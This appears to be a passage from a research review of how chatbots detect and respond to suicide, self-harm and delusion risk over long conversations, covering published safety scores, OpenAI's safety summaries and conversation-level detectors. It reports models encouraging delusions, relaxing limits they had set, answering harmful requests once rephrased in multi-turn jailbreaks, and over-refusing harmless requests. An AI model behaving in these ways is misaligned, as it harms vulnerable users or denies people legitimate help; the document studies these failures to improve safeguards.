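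The same models did well when they took part from the start of the conversation. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and another model grades the transcript. The three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. These relative scores don't show how often the behaviour occurred. Together with the prefilled results, they suggest that Anthropic had done much more to prevent sycophancy than to help its models recover from it.

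Anthropic has released a version of the audit, called Petri, that anyone can run. Anthropic's 4.5 models had the best sycophancy scores among the leading models the company tested in November 2025. Outsiders can repeat that comparison, but they can't repeat the prefilled tests because those use private user conversations.

### What Claude's system prompt adds

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting its multi-turn scores both with and without a system prompt. Its policy experts write a description of a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. These are the suicide and self-harm scores from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1:

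| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

Without a system prompt, these models score lower than the 86% that Opus 4.5 achieved in December 2025. That doesn't show that Claude became less safe, because Anthropic updates its tests between system cards, which can change the same model's score. However, in the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt.

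The margins of error are wide. If they are 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points around 60% implies only about 50 conversations. With so few, even Fable 5's perfect score with the system prompt would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The tests can't reliably rank these four models, but the difference the system prompt makes is too large to be due to chance.

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt cut the share of failed conversations from 40% to 6%. With the right instructions, then, the model could respond much better without further training. But this protection depends on text at the start of the conversation, whose influence may fade. The scores would be more reassuring if Anthropic reported how long the conversations were and whether the benefit lasted for hundreds of messages.

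People who use Claude through another company's app may not get this protection. Developers who build on Claude write their own system prompts, and Anthropic advises them to add comparable safeguards if their users may be in distress. Whether a developer follows that advice could affect users more than which of the four models it chooses.

Many of Fable 5.1's failures were subtler than giving dangerous instructions. The model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping, agreed with users' fears about seeking help, or slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Anthropic found these statements only in replies that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people, so a filter that checked for a referral would have passed those replies. But repeatedly agreeing that helplines are frightening could undermine the referrals over a long conversation.

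Fable 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, in some areas. It was more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. In conversations about eating disorders, it was less likely to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. The second change addresses the dependence that many of the lawsuits allege, which counting dangerous replies would not measure.

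Anthropic also identified a weakness specific to long conversations. Reviewers who read transcripts on other harmful subjects found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The second pattern fits the definition of erosion, while the first is a failure of early judgement that could happen at any length. Anthropic wrote that neither pattern was pervasive, but that maintaining a judgement over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement".

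Anthropic has since released a successor, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September scores no longer describe its newest model.

### Comparing the companies with each other and with outside tests

OpenAI's 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of replies, while Anthropic's 60% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt is a share of conversations, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If each of Anthropic's conversations had 20 replies and failures were independent, a 60% pass rate would mean that about 97.5% of replies were appropriate, because 0.975^20 is about 0.60. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol would get through only about 12% of conversations without a failure.

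That calculation doesn't show that Claude is safer, because the companies use different simulated users and standards. For example, a mildly unhelpful statement may fail Anthropic's test without violating OpenAI's policy. A fair comparison would need the same simulated users, graders and method of counting failures for both models.

Comparable scores from Google are hard to find, so much of the evidence on Gemini comes from outside experiments. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro became riskier as the researchers prefilled more of a delusional conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 became safer, which fits its high score for recovery in Anthropic's prefilled test. GPT-5.2 Instant also became safer, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it had made its models more reliable in long conversations.

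Moore and colleagues used real transcripts and got results less favourable to OpenAI. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, and it failed more often when the conversation history was longer. OpenAI's dynamic test found lower rates of unsafe replies in models released around that time, with 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 16.1% for the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Moore and colleagues' small sample may explain part of the difference. Their standard may explain another part, because a reply that neither encourages nor discourages self-harm could fail their test but pass OpenAI's.

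Outsiders can also test the finished product, with all its safeguards switched on. Common Sense Media did this in the tests that Oregon cites in its lawsuit, and found that ChatGPT gave no crisis or medical resource for about a quarter of the prompts that called for one. A model that never writes disallowed content can still do badly on this measure by leaving out help.

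## OpenAI's safety summaries and the shift from judging messages to tracking a situation

A person's need for help may be clear only from several messages taken together. For example, a hypothetical user, Mara, returns to the same chat for several months. She mentions a death early on, later gives away her cat, and much later asks for help with a letter.

| Turn | What Mara writes | Message-level classification | Situation tracking |
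|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Her brother died in the spring and the flat feels empty. | Grief, with no mention of self-harm. Reply with sympathy. | A recent loss, and she may live alone. Reply with sympathy and keep this on record. |
| 61 | A neighbour is taking her cat for good. How can she help him settle? | Pet care. Answer the question. | She is giving up a companion soon after a death. Answer, and ask what has changed. |
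| 243 | She wants help wording a letter for her sister to open "after". | Writing help. Draft the letter. | Possibly a farewell. Before drafting, ask what "after" means and whether she is thinking about suicide. |

Message-level classification gets each message right on its own terms, and a filter that blocked requests about cats or letters would be useless.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how several weak signs can combine into a stronger one. Suppose one user in 2,000 is at serious risk of suicide, and that people at risk are three times as likely as others to mention a recent death, five times as likely to give away a pet, and 20 times as likely to ask for a letter like this one. The letter alone would put Mara's risk at about 1%. If the signs are independent, all three multiply the odds by 3 × 5 × 20 = 300, which puts her risk at about 13%. That is high enough to justify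 a direct question, but not a call to the police.

Now suppose that at turn 118 Mara wrote that she had accepted a job in Montreal. Her new building doesn't allow pets, and the letter is for her sister to open after the plane has left. Someone moving abroad might well give up her cat and write a goodbye letter whether or not she is suicidal. If the cat no longer counts as evidence and the letter only doubles the odds, the three signs together multiply the odds by six, and the risk falls to about 0.3%. A tracking system that recorded the death, the cat and the letter but not the new job would wrongly treat an affectionate goodbye letter as a suicide note.

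The job doesn't rule out danger, since people can emigrate while grieving or give a false reason for a request. In case studies of conversations that include images, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) found that several models refused an unsafe request, then answered it once the user rephrased it as questions that looked legitimate on their own. Other models gave too little help to people with harmless aims. Situation tracking has to avoid both errors by raising or lowering the estimate of risk as new facts arrive. In Mara's case, the simplest way to get the missing fact is to ask her.

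### Checking the rules inside the model

Even a model that reads the whole transcript may judge a message too narrowly in its own reasoning, just as a separate filter can. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The method teaches these models the text of OpenAI's safety policies and how to reason about them.

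OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It takes prompts already sorted into safety categories, puts the policy for the relevant category in the system prompt, and has a model write answers whose reasoning refers to that policy. A second model that can read the policies filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains on what remains, so the finished model has to recall the rules without seeing them in the prompt. In a final reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI uses the second model's scores to reward reasoning that leads to compliant answers.

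In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple letter code how to take untraceable payments for an adult website. The model decodes the request, checks it against the policy, classifies it as seeking help with wrongdoing, and refuses. *STAR-1* (2025), a version of the method developed outside OpenAI, explicitly assigns every request to one or more of eight safety categories. Each category has its own policy, with an objective and rules for responding.

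If a model first checks which rule covers the latest request, it may find none that covers Mara's letter. It would then draft the letter, even though turns 5 and 61 are still in its context window.

But the method does not require this mistake, because a prompt can contain a whole conversation and a policy can tell the model to consider what the user disclosed earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec to ask for closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. A model that has learned that rule should take turn 5 into account. Classifiers that reason do not have to make the mistake either. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reads a developer's policy, reasons about a piece of content, and returns a decision. A developer could in principle give it a full conversation and a policy about gradual warning signs.

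Deliberative alignment is also unlikely to explain the harm alleged in the best-known lawsuits. OpenAI introduced it for its o-series reasoning models, whereas Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, one of the older models OpenAI compared them with.

### Whether models overlook earlier signs

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how well the same model uses earlier cues when trained with and without deliberative alignment. The evidence that reasoning about rules makes models neglect the user's situation is therefore indirect.

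*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) separates how dangerous a request sounds from how dangerous the answer would be. Its 600 requests vary the two independently, for example by following an alarming background with a harmless question. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 57% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. It answered 18% of the harmful requests that sounded innocent, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. Extra reasoning seems to have made this model more sensitive to wording but only slightly better at judging consequences.

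The finding has limited bearing on Mara's letter. Every test used a single request, so there were no earlier messages to overlook, and the model's main fault was refusing too often. Several other reasoning models in the comparison showed a different pattern, refusing few harmless requests and answering most of the harmful ones.

Wu and colleagues also compared a prompt that told a small Qwen model to be safe with one that told it to think about consequences. When attackers reworded harmful requests persuasively, the model answered 73% of them with no special prompt, 35% with the safety prompt and 27% with the consequences prompt. The consequences prompt also led the model to answer more harmless questions, but it worked no better than the safety prompt against two attacks that were more technical. Telling a model to think about what will happen to people may therefore help it refuse some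 disguised requests that it would answer if told only to be safe.

The *DailySafe* results on everyday hazards are evidence that leading models do not generally neglect earlier messages, because the models used a fact from one message to judge a later request. When the researchers changed the earlier message to remove the danger, the models switched to supporting the plan in 70% to 83% (depending on the model) of the cases where they had intervened.

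In a second experiment, the researchers combined all of a user's messages and images into one long request. The average share of safe results across 16 models fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.2%, although it should have risen if models were losing track of facts because the user had spread them over several turns. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by almost six percentage points, while MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large open model from Xiaomi, fell by nearly eleven. These conversations had only three or four user turns, so they can't show what happens over hundreds.

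Even so, strong models sometimes miss a connection. In one *DailySafe* case, a user packs her partner's pacemaker card and later mentions a new breathing mask with magnetic clips. Then, in bed beside her partner, she asks the model to add train tickets to tomorrow's list. Magnets at that distance can interfere with a pacemaker. Two of three leading models stopped to warn her, and the third continued with the list.

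Other research suggests that models often recognise danger without acting on it. In *DistressBench* (2026), models recognised a crisis in 36,337 conversations but failed at least one requirement for directing the user to help in 35.3% of them. The failure rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. *CL-bench Life* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks unrelated to safety, where models misused information from the context more often than they ignored it.

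*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this gap directly by simulating 30 people in distress, each with and without a delusion. When asked to assess the user during the most dangerous phase, models found at least moderate distress in nearly all cases, with or without the delusion. But OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users towards help in 37.2% of its replies to users without a delusion and only 8.3% of its replies to users with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such drop.

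In the delusional conversations, the weaker models tended not to intervene after a series of replies that accepted the user's premises. In the ordinary distress conversations, the same pattern was associated with slightly more intervention. Aquilina and colleagues therefore suspect that each unchallenged delusional premise makes it harder for the model to step in later. If they're right, a model needs to track what its own earlier replies have conceded as well as what the user has disclosed.

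### What OpenAI changed in May 2026

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced two changes meant to help ChatGPT connect later requests with earlier signs of danger. Both cover suicide, self-harm and harm to other people. The company may extend the approach to biology and cybersecurity.

With advice from mental health experts, OpenAI revised its policies and trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge gradually and to respond more carefully to later requests because of them. This training builds on an earlier method called safe completions, in which the model answers the safe part of a request and withholds the rest. In Mara's case, ChatGPT could respond kindly to her wish to write to her sister and ask what the letter was for before drafting it.

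The other change covers separate chats. If Mara asked for the letter in a new chat, the transcript wouldn't mention her brother's death or the cat, and even a model that took every message into account would find only a request for writing help. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that models repeatedly struggled with indirect or ambiguous messages from people in crisis, and that missing context contributed to many of the harmful replies.

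OpenAI's answer is the safety summary, a short factual note about earlier events that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A separate model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT can read a note in a later chat only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps each note for a "limited time" but hasn't published how long that is. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much history to include, and how long ChatGPT should consider the note.

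This is situation tracking in a restricted form. The 377 flags allegedly raised on Adam Raine's messages could at most have shown that something was wrong, whereas a note can describe what has happened. But OpenAI limits the notes to safety-relevant facts, which could make them one-sided. A note on Mara might include the death and the cat but leave out the job in Montreal, which didn't look relevant to her safety when she mentioned it. The restriction protects her privacy but may exclude the fact that explains the letter.

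The time limit involves a similar compromise. If Mara wrote about the death in March and the letter in November, a note that expired after a month would be gone by then. A note that lasted for years could lead ChatGPT to treat her as fragile long after she had recovered.

A summary may also do harm if the model can't use it properly. Aquilina and colleagues had four open models summarise the conversation before each reply, and the odds of directing the user to help fell by 39%. At that rate, a model that directed users to help in 30% of replies would do so in only about 21%. The researchers suspect that the summaries repeated the delusion. General advice on how to reply made no clear difference, but the odds rose by 91% when the model first assessed whether the user was delusional and then received advice on how to respond.

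OpenAI's design avoids some of these problems. A specialised model writes the notes, which cover only safety, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to use them. But the experiment shows that giving a model a summary isn't protective in itself, so the value of the notes depends heavily on that training.

### Gains without starting points

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated conversations where the risk became clearer over time, but reported only how much the scores improved. The table adds the highest score ChatGPT could have had on each test before the update, assuming the gains are relative. For example, a score that rose by 50% must have started at about 67% or lower (100 ÷ 1.5), because it can't exceed 100%.

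| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several chats, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several chats, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

Before the update, ChatGPT must have failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm tests, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points.

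A 50% relative gain could leave the new scores excellent or poor. A rise from 60% to 90% removes three quarters of the failures, but a rise from 20% to 30% still leaves seven conversations in ten without the intended response.

The ceiling of 67% also qualifies OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the two tests must have differed greatly in difficulty or in what they counted as success. Perhaps the earlier conversations included more explicit requests for dangerous information, which a model can refuse without considering earlier messages.

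The results for several chats come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the new training, although it could by running the same model with the summaries switched off. The gains also may not carry over to later models. In OpenAI's tests with simulated users, the share of unsafe replies about self-harm fell after a June update, then tripled with GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

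OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower figure could mean that two thirds of the notes had one small flaw each. If the scale starts at 1, it could also mean that about one note in six got the lowest possible score and the rest were perfect. The average can't distinguish these cases, which would affect users very differently. The scores also don't measure how often the system failed to write a note when it should have.

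### What happens after detection

Once danger is recognised, the mildest response is to change what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to calm the conversation, refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm, and direct people to local helplines, emergency services, professionals or people they trust. In Mara's case, ChatGPT would first ask about the letter. If she turned out to be moving abroad, the question would cause only a moment's awkwardness.

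ChatGPT may also suggest a break after extended use. That could interrupt something like the three weeks of encouragement Allan Brooks received, but it is a poor response to a person in immediate danger because it might leave them alone at the worst moment. The reminder depends on the length of the session, which has little to do with Mara's risk.

OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models in 2025. The new model continues from the previous model's replies, and has to correct them if they accepted a delusion or offered to help with a farewell letter. In Anthropic's tests with prefilled conversations, which measure this ability, some Claude models recovered well from poor replies about self-harm but badly from sycophancy.

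Stronger responses involve other people. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of acute distress. For adults, OpenAI added Trusted Contact in May 2026. The user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then examine the case. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason and a link to expert guidance, but no quotations from the chat.

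This procedure gives the user a chance to explain or to ask for help directly before anyone else hears about it. But it works only if the user has set it up in advance. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and family, as several of the lawsuits describe, may have nobody to name or may not want to name anyone.

Under the policy OpenAI described in August 2025, reviewers could involve the police only over threats to other people. Each step calls for more certainty than the one before it, because a mistaken alert to a friend can embarrass someone, but a mistaken police visit can be dangerous. Mara's 13% would justify asking her a question, and her answer should decide whether anything more follows.

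OpenAI describes safety summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies. It hasn't said whether the monitoring that triggers alerts also uses them, or whether reviewers can read them.

### When history outweighs a plain statement

Critics have objected that OpenAI's alerts rely too much on an account's history. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the Common Sense Media tests that Oregon cites in its lawsuit. In those tests, new accounts produced no parental alerts even when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, suspects that alerts depend on an account's history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes.

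If so, OpenAI has introduced the opposite fault to that of message-level classification, which misses danger that no single message reveals. A system should use history to recognise such danger, but it shouldn't need history to act when one message makes the danger obvious. A plain statement of suicidal intent should be enough for a response, whether it comes in a user's first message or the thousandth.

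The testers also registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never moved to the teenage version over many days of testing. OpenAI says it estimates age from several signals, including how people use the service. The model evidently processed the statement, but the system that sets the account's protections either didn't receive it or gave it too little weight.

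The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version until it is safe. The institute accepts money from the AI industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says it decides independently what to publish. Its tests can't show which component failed, or whether the missing alerts were related to safety summaries.

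### Overreaction, privacy and trust

A system that stores warning signs may also treat harmless conversations as dangerous. OpenAI tested for this by comparing replies in everyday chats with and without the added safety summaries. Quality was broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference for either version, which suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse.

That answer is weaker for someone in Mara's position. The people most likely to suffer from overreaction have a history of distress or resemble someone in danger, such as a grieving emigrant, a crime novelist or a nurse. An average over everyday chats would barely reflect their experience. A more demanding test would use pairs of conversations that end with the same alarming request, only one of which includes an innocent explanation earlier, much as *DailySafe* does for household hazards.

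Knowing more about a user can also help in judging what is safe. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that evaluators who knew a user's circumstances rated the same kind of advice as less safe than evaluators who didn't, especially for highly vulnerable users. Adding realistic personal details to the user's prompt made the replies to highly vulnerable users only slightly safer. Good answers therefore seem to require some access to sensitive information, though that access isn't enough to ensure them.

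Safety summaries contain highly private information. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning off memory or personalisation doesn't disable the use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Temporary chats, which people may choose because they don't want a record, may also draw on earlier conversations for safety purposes, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* also treats safety context as separate from the settings for memory and model training.

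Users can view, correct and delete much of what ordinary memory holds about them, but OpenAI's help pages describe no such controls for safety summaries. The pages also don't state whether deleting a chat deletes a summary based on it, or whether a temporary chat can lead to a summary. Someone whose summary contains a mistake may have no way of finding out, and the factual accuracy score of 4.34 implies that some summaries do contain mistakes.

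OpenAI defends the notes as rare, narrow and temporary, and says ChatGPT doesn't use them to personalise ordinary replies. There is also a practical case against letting people opt out. A user planning to harm someone would have good reason to turn the feature off, and so might a suicidal person who didn't want anyone to interfere. This supports keeping the notes, but not hiding their contents from the people they describe.

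Secrecy can also make tracking less effective. Mara might not have mentioned her brother if she had thought software would write a note about her state of mind. Users who fear being recorded may say less, use coded language or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, which would leave the system fewer warning signs to connect. Trusted Contact handles this better because adults choose to join, learn of a possible alert before it goes out, and can remove their contact at any time.

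The notes could also matter in court if a company denies that it could have known what a user planned. A court would have to decide whether text that only software had written and read counts as the company's knowledge. The possibility that it does gives OpenAI a legal reason to keep notes brief and delete them early, even if a different retention period might make more clinical sense.

If users could read the notes about them, Mara could add that she is moving to Montreal. But a person in crisis might open a file describing them as a suicide risk, and an abusive partner with access to the account might read it too. OpenAI could reduce that danger by having ChatGPT bring up the earlier disclosure in conversation when it affects a reply, and ask whether it still applies.

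## Detectors that score a whole conversation

OpenAI's safety summaries describe earlier warning signs in words, and the chatbot must then use those summaries well. A detector that runs outside the chatbot can instead keep a numerical estimate of risk and update it after every message. It can raise an alert even when the chatbot's own replies have gone wrong.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, set out the general rule. After turn t, the detector estimates

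p_t = P(the conversation is unsafe, given all messages up to turn t).

A conversation-level detector computes a score p_t from the whole conversation through message t, while a message-level classifier would use message t alone. The detector raises an alert the first time p_t reaches a threshold τ, which the developer chooses. This rule is older than ChatGPT, and *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022) describes the same approach for social media posts, with the threshold controlling how long the software waits before raising an alert.

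### Adding up weak signs

One simple way to combine messages is a cumulative sum. The detector adds each message's score to a running total, subtracts the score that a harmless message typically gets, and never lets the total fall below zero:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + r_t − k).

Here r_t is the score of the latest message and k is the typical harmless score. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a detector that applies this method to transformed scores to catch people who try to extract forbidden material over several messages. The invented example below uses untransformed scores, with k at 0.10. A filter that reads each message alone would step in at 0.50, and the conversation detector raises an alert at 0.80.

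| User's message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.90 (alert) |

No message scores above 0.40, so the message filter never acts, but the running total crosses its threshold at the sixth message.

Subtracting k stops long harmless conversations from setting off the alarm. Without it, 40 messages scoring only 0.02 each would add up to 0.80. But the subtraction also erases earlier evidence. Each of those harmless messages lowers the total by 0.08, so three of them would erase the 0.20 that message 2 added. In Mara's case, dozens of ordinary messages separated her brother's death from the news about the cat, and the total would have returned to zero in between. A cumulative sum is therefore better at detecting a burst of weak signs than signs scattered over months.

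A detector could avoid losing earlier context by rereading the entire conversation after every message, but over 100 messages it would have to process 5,050 messages in total (1 + 2 + … + 100) instead of 100. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) notes this extra computation. It also reports that the average score of separate exchanges closely tracked the score for the whole conversation, so scoring exchanges separately may be good enough for comparing chatbots. The average is less useful for deciding when to step in, because it is calculated afterwards.

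Hu and colleagues reduce the work by condensing each message into a list of numbers and having a second network compare the lists. In a test of 14,038 conversations, their detector found 92.1% of the multi-turn attacks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. These figures are for classifying whole conversations, not for flagging them partway through. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages, so it would have lost Mara's first disclosure long before she asked for the letter.

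### Drift, disclosure and falling refusals

Mishra and colleagues built a detector around their definition of risk that accumulates over a conversation. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework combines three signals:

- **Drift** is the distance between what the user first asked for and what the conversation is about now.
- **Disclosure** measures how much the chatbot has revealed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight for sensitive details.
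- **Falling refusals** measures whether the chatbot has been refusing less often over the last six turns. (Mishra and colleagues count a message and its reply as one turn.)

The framework rescales each signal to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them with fixed weights:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals.

The suggested threshold for a warning is 0.45. Signals of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 give a score of 0.14 + 0.225 + 0.12 = 0.485, which would trigger a warning.

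This weighted sum did little better than guessing when Mishra and colleagues tested it on artificial eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless exchanges on similar topics. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, was 0.60. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, the weighted sum also flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations.

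A small neural network trained on the same signals and a few other features reached 0.993. But its score fell to 0.829 when the researchers had a language model reword the conversations, so it had partly learned the phrases in the test. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 with either wording. A version of that network trained on four types of attack averaged only 0.647 on other types.

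Choosing a threshold proved harder than ranking conversations. On 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, the basic network had an AUROC of 0.919, but it caught only 20.7% of the attacks when using the threshold set on artificial conversations. In a sample of 1,000 ordinary chats, the version trained to ignore the type of attack flagged every chat at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. A small change in how people write could therefore make a detector like this go from flagging almost no chats to flagging almost all of them.

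General-purpose safety models that read the full transcript often did better. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the attacks written by people, though Llama Guard scored only 0.695. Mishra and colleagues prefer their network where speed matters, because Qwen3Guard takes about a second per conversation. The network's speed advantage shrinks as conversations get longer. Computing the three signals took 0.07 seconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn one.

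The signals are also better suited to detecting attackers than people in distress. Mara asks for nothing forbidden, so the chatbot has no refusals that could become less frequent. The disclosure signal measures only what the chatbot reveals, so it misses what she reveals. Drift rises whenever anyone changes the subject. In one comparison of three-turn conversations, the weighted sum of the signals usually ranked ordinary chats as more dangerous than attacks.

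### The direction of the chatbot's replies

A detector can instead focus on what the chatbot writes. Before writing each fragment of a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes GAUGE, a system that uses these probabilities. At each step, GAUGE computes how likely the model was to write each word on a list of emotional words. It then averages the results over the reply to get a list of numbers, z, which reflects words the model nearly used as well as those it used.

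Park and colleagues learned a harmful direction, λ, from example dialogues labelled safe or harmful. Training moved λ towards the z of each harmful dialogue and away from the z of each safe one. GAUGE scores a new reply by the cosine of the angle between λ and z. A score of 1 means the reply points the same way as the harmful examples, 0 means it is unrelated to them, and −1 means it points the opposite way.

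With Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot, GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard. An AUROC of 0.67 means that GAUGE scored a harmful dialogue higher than a harmless one only about two times in three. Of 299 prompts about risks to children, 6.0% got past GAUGE and 97.3% got past Llama Guard. That gap is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate on harmless questions, because a filter that blocked every prompt would also stop all the harmful ones.

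GAUGE may also score empathy as harmful. Park and colleagues give the example "I understand why you feel hopeless", which could score high because of its negative words. A chatbot tuned to keep its score low might avoid naming a user's feelings. In the main test, each dialogue received a single score, so the results don't show whether GAUGE can detect a slow change over hundreds of messages. A developer could test this by keeping a running total of its scores. GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time, but it needs the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for closed models.

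### A detector checked by psychologists

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for people in distress. A small classifier reads each new message together with everything before it, and errs on the side of flagging too many messages. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, rechecks the flagged messages and dismisses false alarms such as figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms a risk, the system adds instructions for the chatbot's next reply, such as to ask for clarification when the signs are ambiguous.

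The researchers tested detection on 400 conversations with simulated patients, whose stories came from real accounts of mental health problems. Five licensed psychologists provided the reference labels. A conversation counted as risky if at least one psychologist who read it found a risk that called for action. The system identified 92% of the risky conversations (its sensitivity) and 85% of the safe ones (its specificity).

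The system performed about as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in those of up to 10 (a turn seems to mean a message and its reply). Only 47 conversations were longer than 18 turns, too few for a firm conclusion. The test therefore provides no evidence about conversations of several hundred messages, or about risk that builds across separate chats, which the system doesn't track.

The system was less accurate about timing. It recognised only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists marked as risky. Its first alert came at the same turn as the psychologists' first mark in 55.3% of the risky conversations, later in 34.8% and earlier in 1.9%. It missed the remaining 8%.

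Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the psychologists often disagreed with each other, so a system that matched one of them perfectly would still be early or late by another's judgment. Of the 426 conversations that more than one psychologist found risky, they chose the same starting turn in only 61.3%. In another 25.4%, their choices were more than one turn apart.

The alerts improved the chatbots' replies. The estimated chance of a proportionate response to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. But the psychologists rated responses only in risky conversations, so the study doesn't show how false alarms affect other users. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which funded the study, and the tenth has received an honorarium from the company.

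### Warning signs that cluster

If a single reply is weak evidence, a detector can look for repetition. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval*, compared with 1.5% in a random sample of general chats.

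The researchers measured clustering with lift, which is how often a behaviour appears after an earlier detection divided by how often it appears overall. A lift of 1 means no connection. From one reply to the next, lift ranged from about 3.6 for claims of emotion to 7.3 for encouraging attachment. If encouraging attachment appeared in 2% of replies overall, it would appear in about 15% of those that followed another instance. Different behaviours also occurred together in the same reply, with lifts from 3.6 to 15.3. The researchers excluded encouragement of privacy violations from these figures because it was too rare to measure.

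Lift can be high even when no reply influences another. Suppose a behaviour appears at random in half the replies of one conversation in ten, and never in the others. Its overall rate is 5%, but after one instance the chance of another in the next reply is 50%, so the lift is 10. The cause may not matter much for monitoring, because repeated flags point to an unusual conversation either way. But the study measures what chatbots write, and Akpinar and colleagues don't claim to know which patterns lead to harm.

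### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 95% of these would find 475. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 999,500 messages, it would raise 9,995 false alarms, and only 4.5% of its 10,470 flags would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of real cases.

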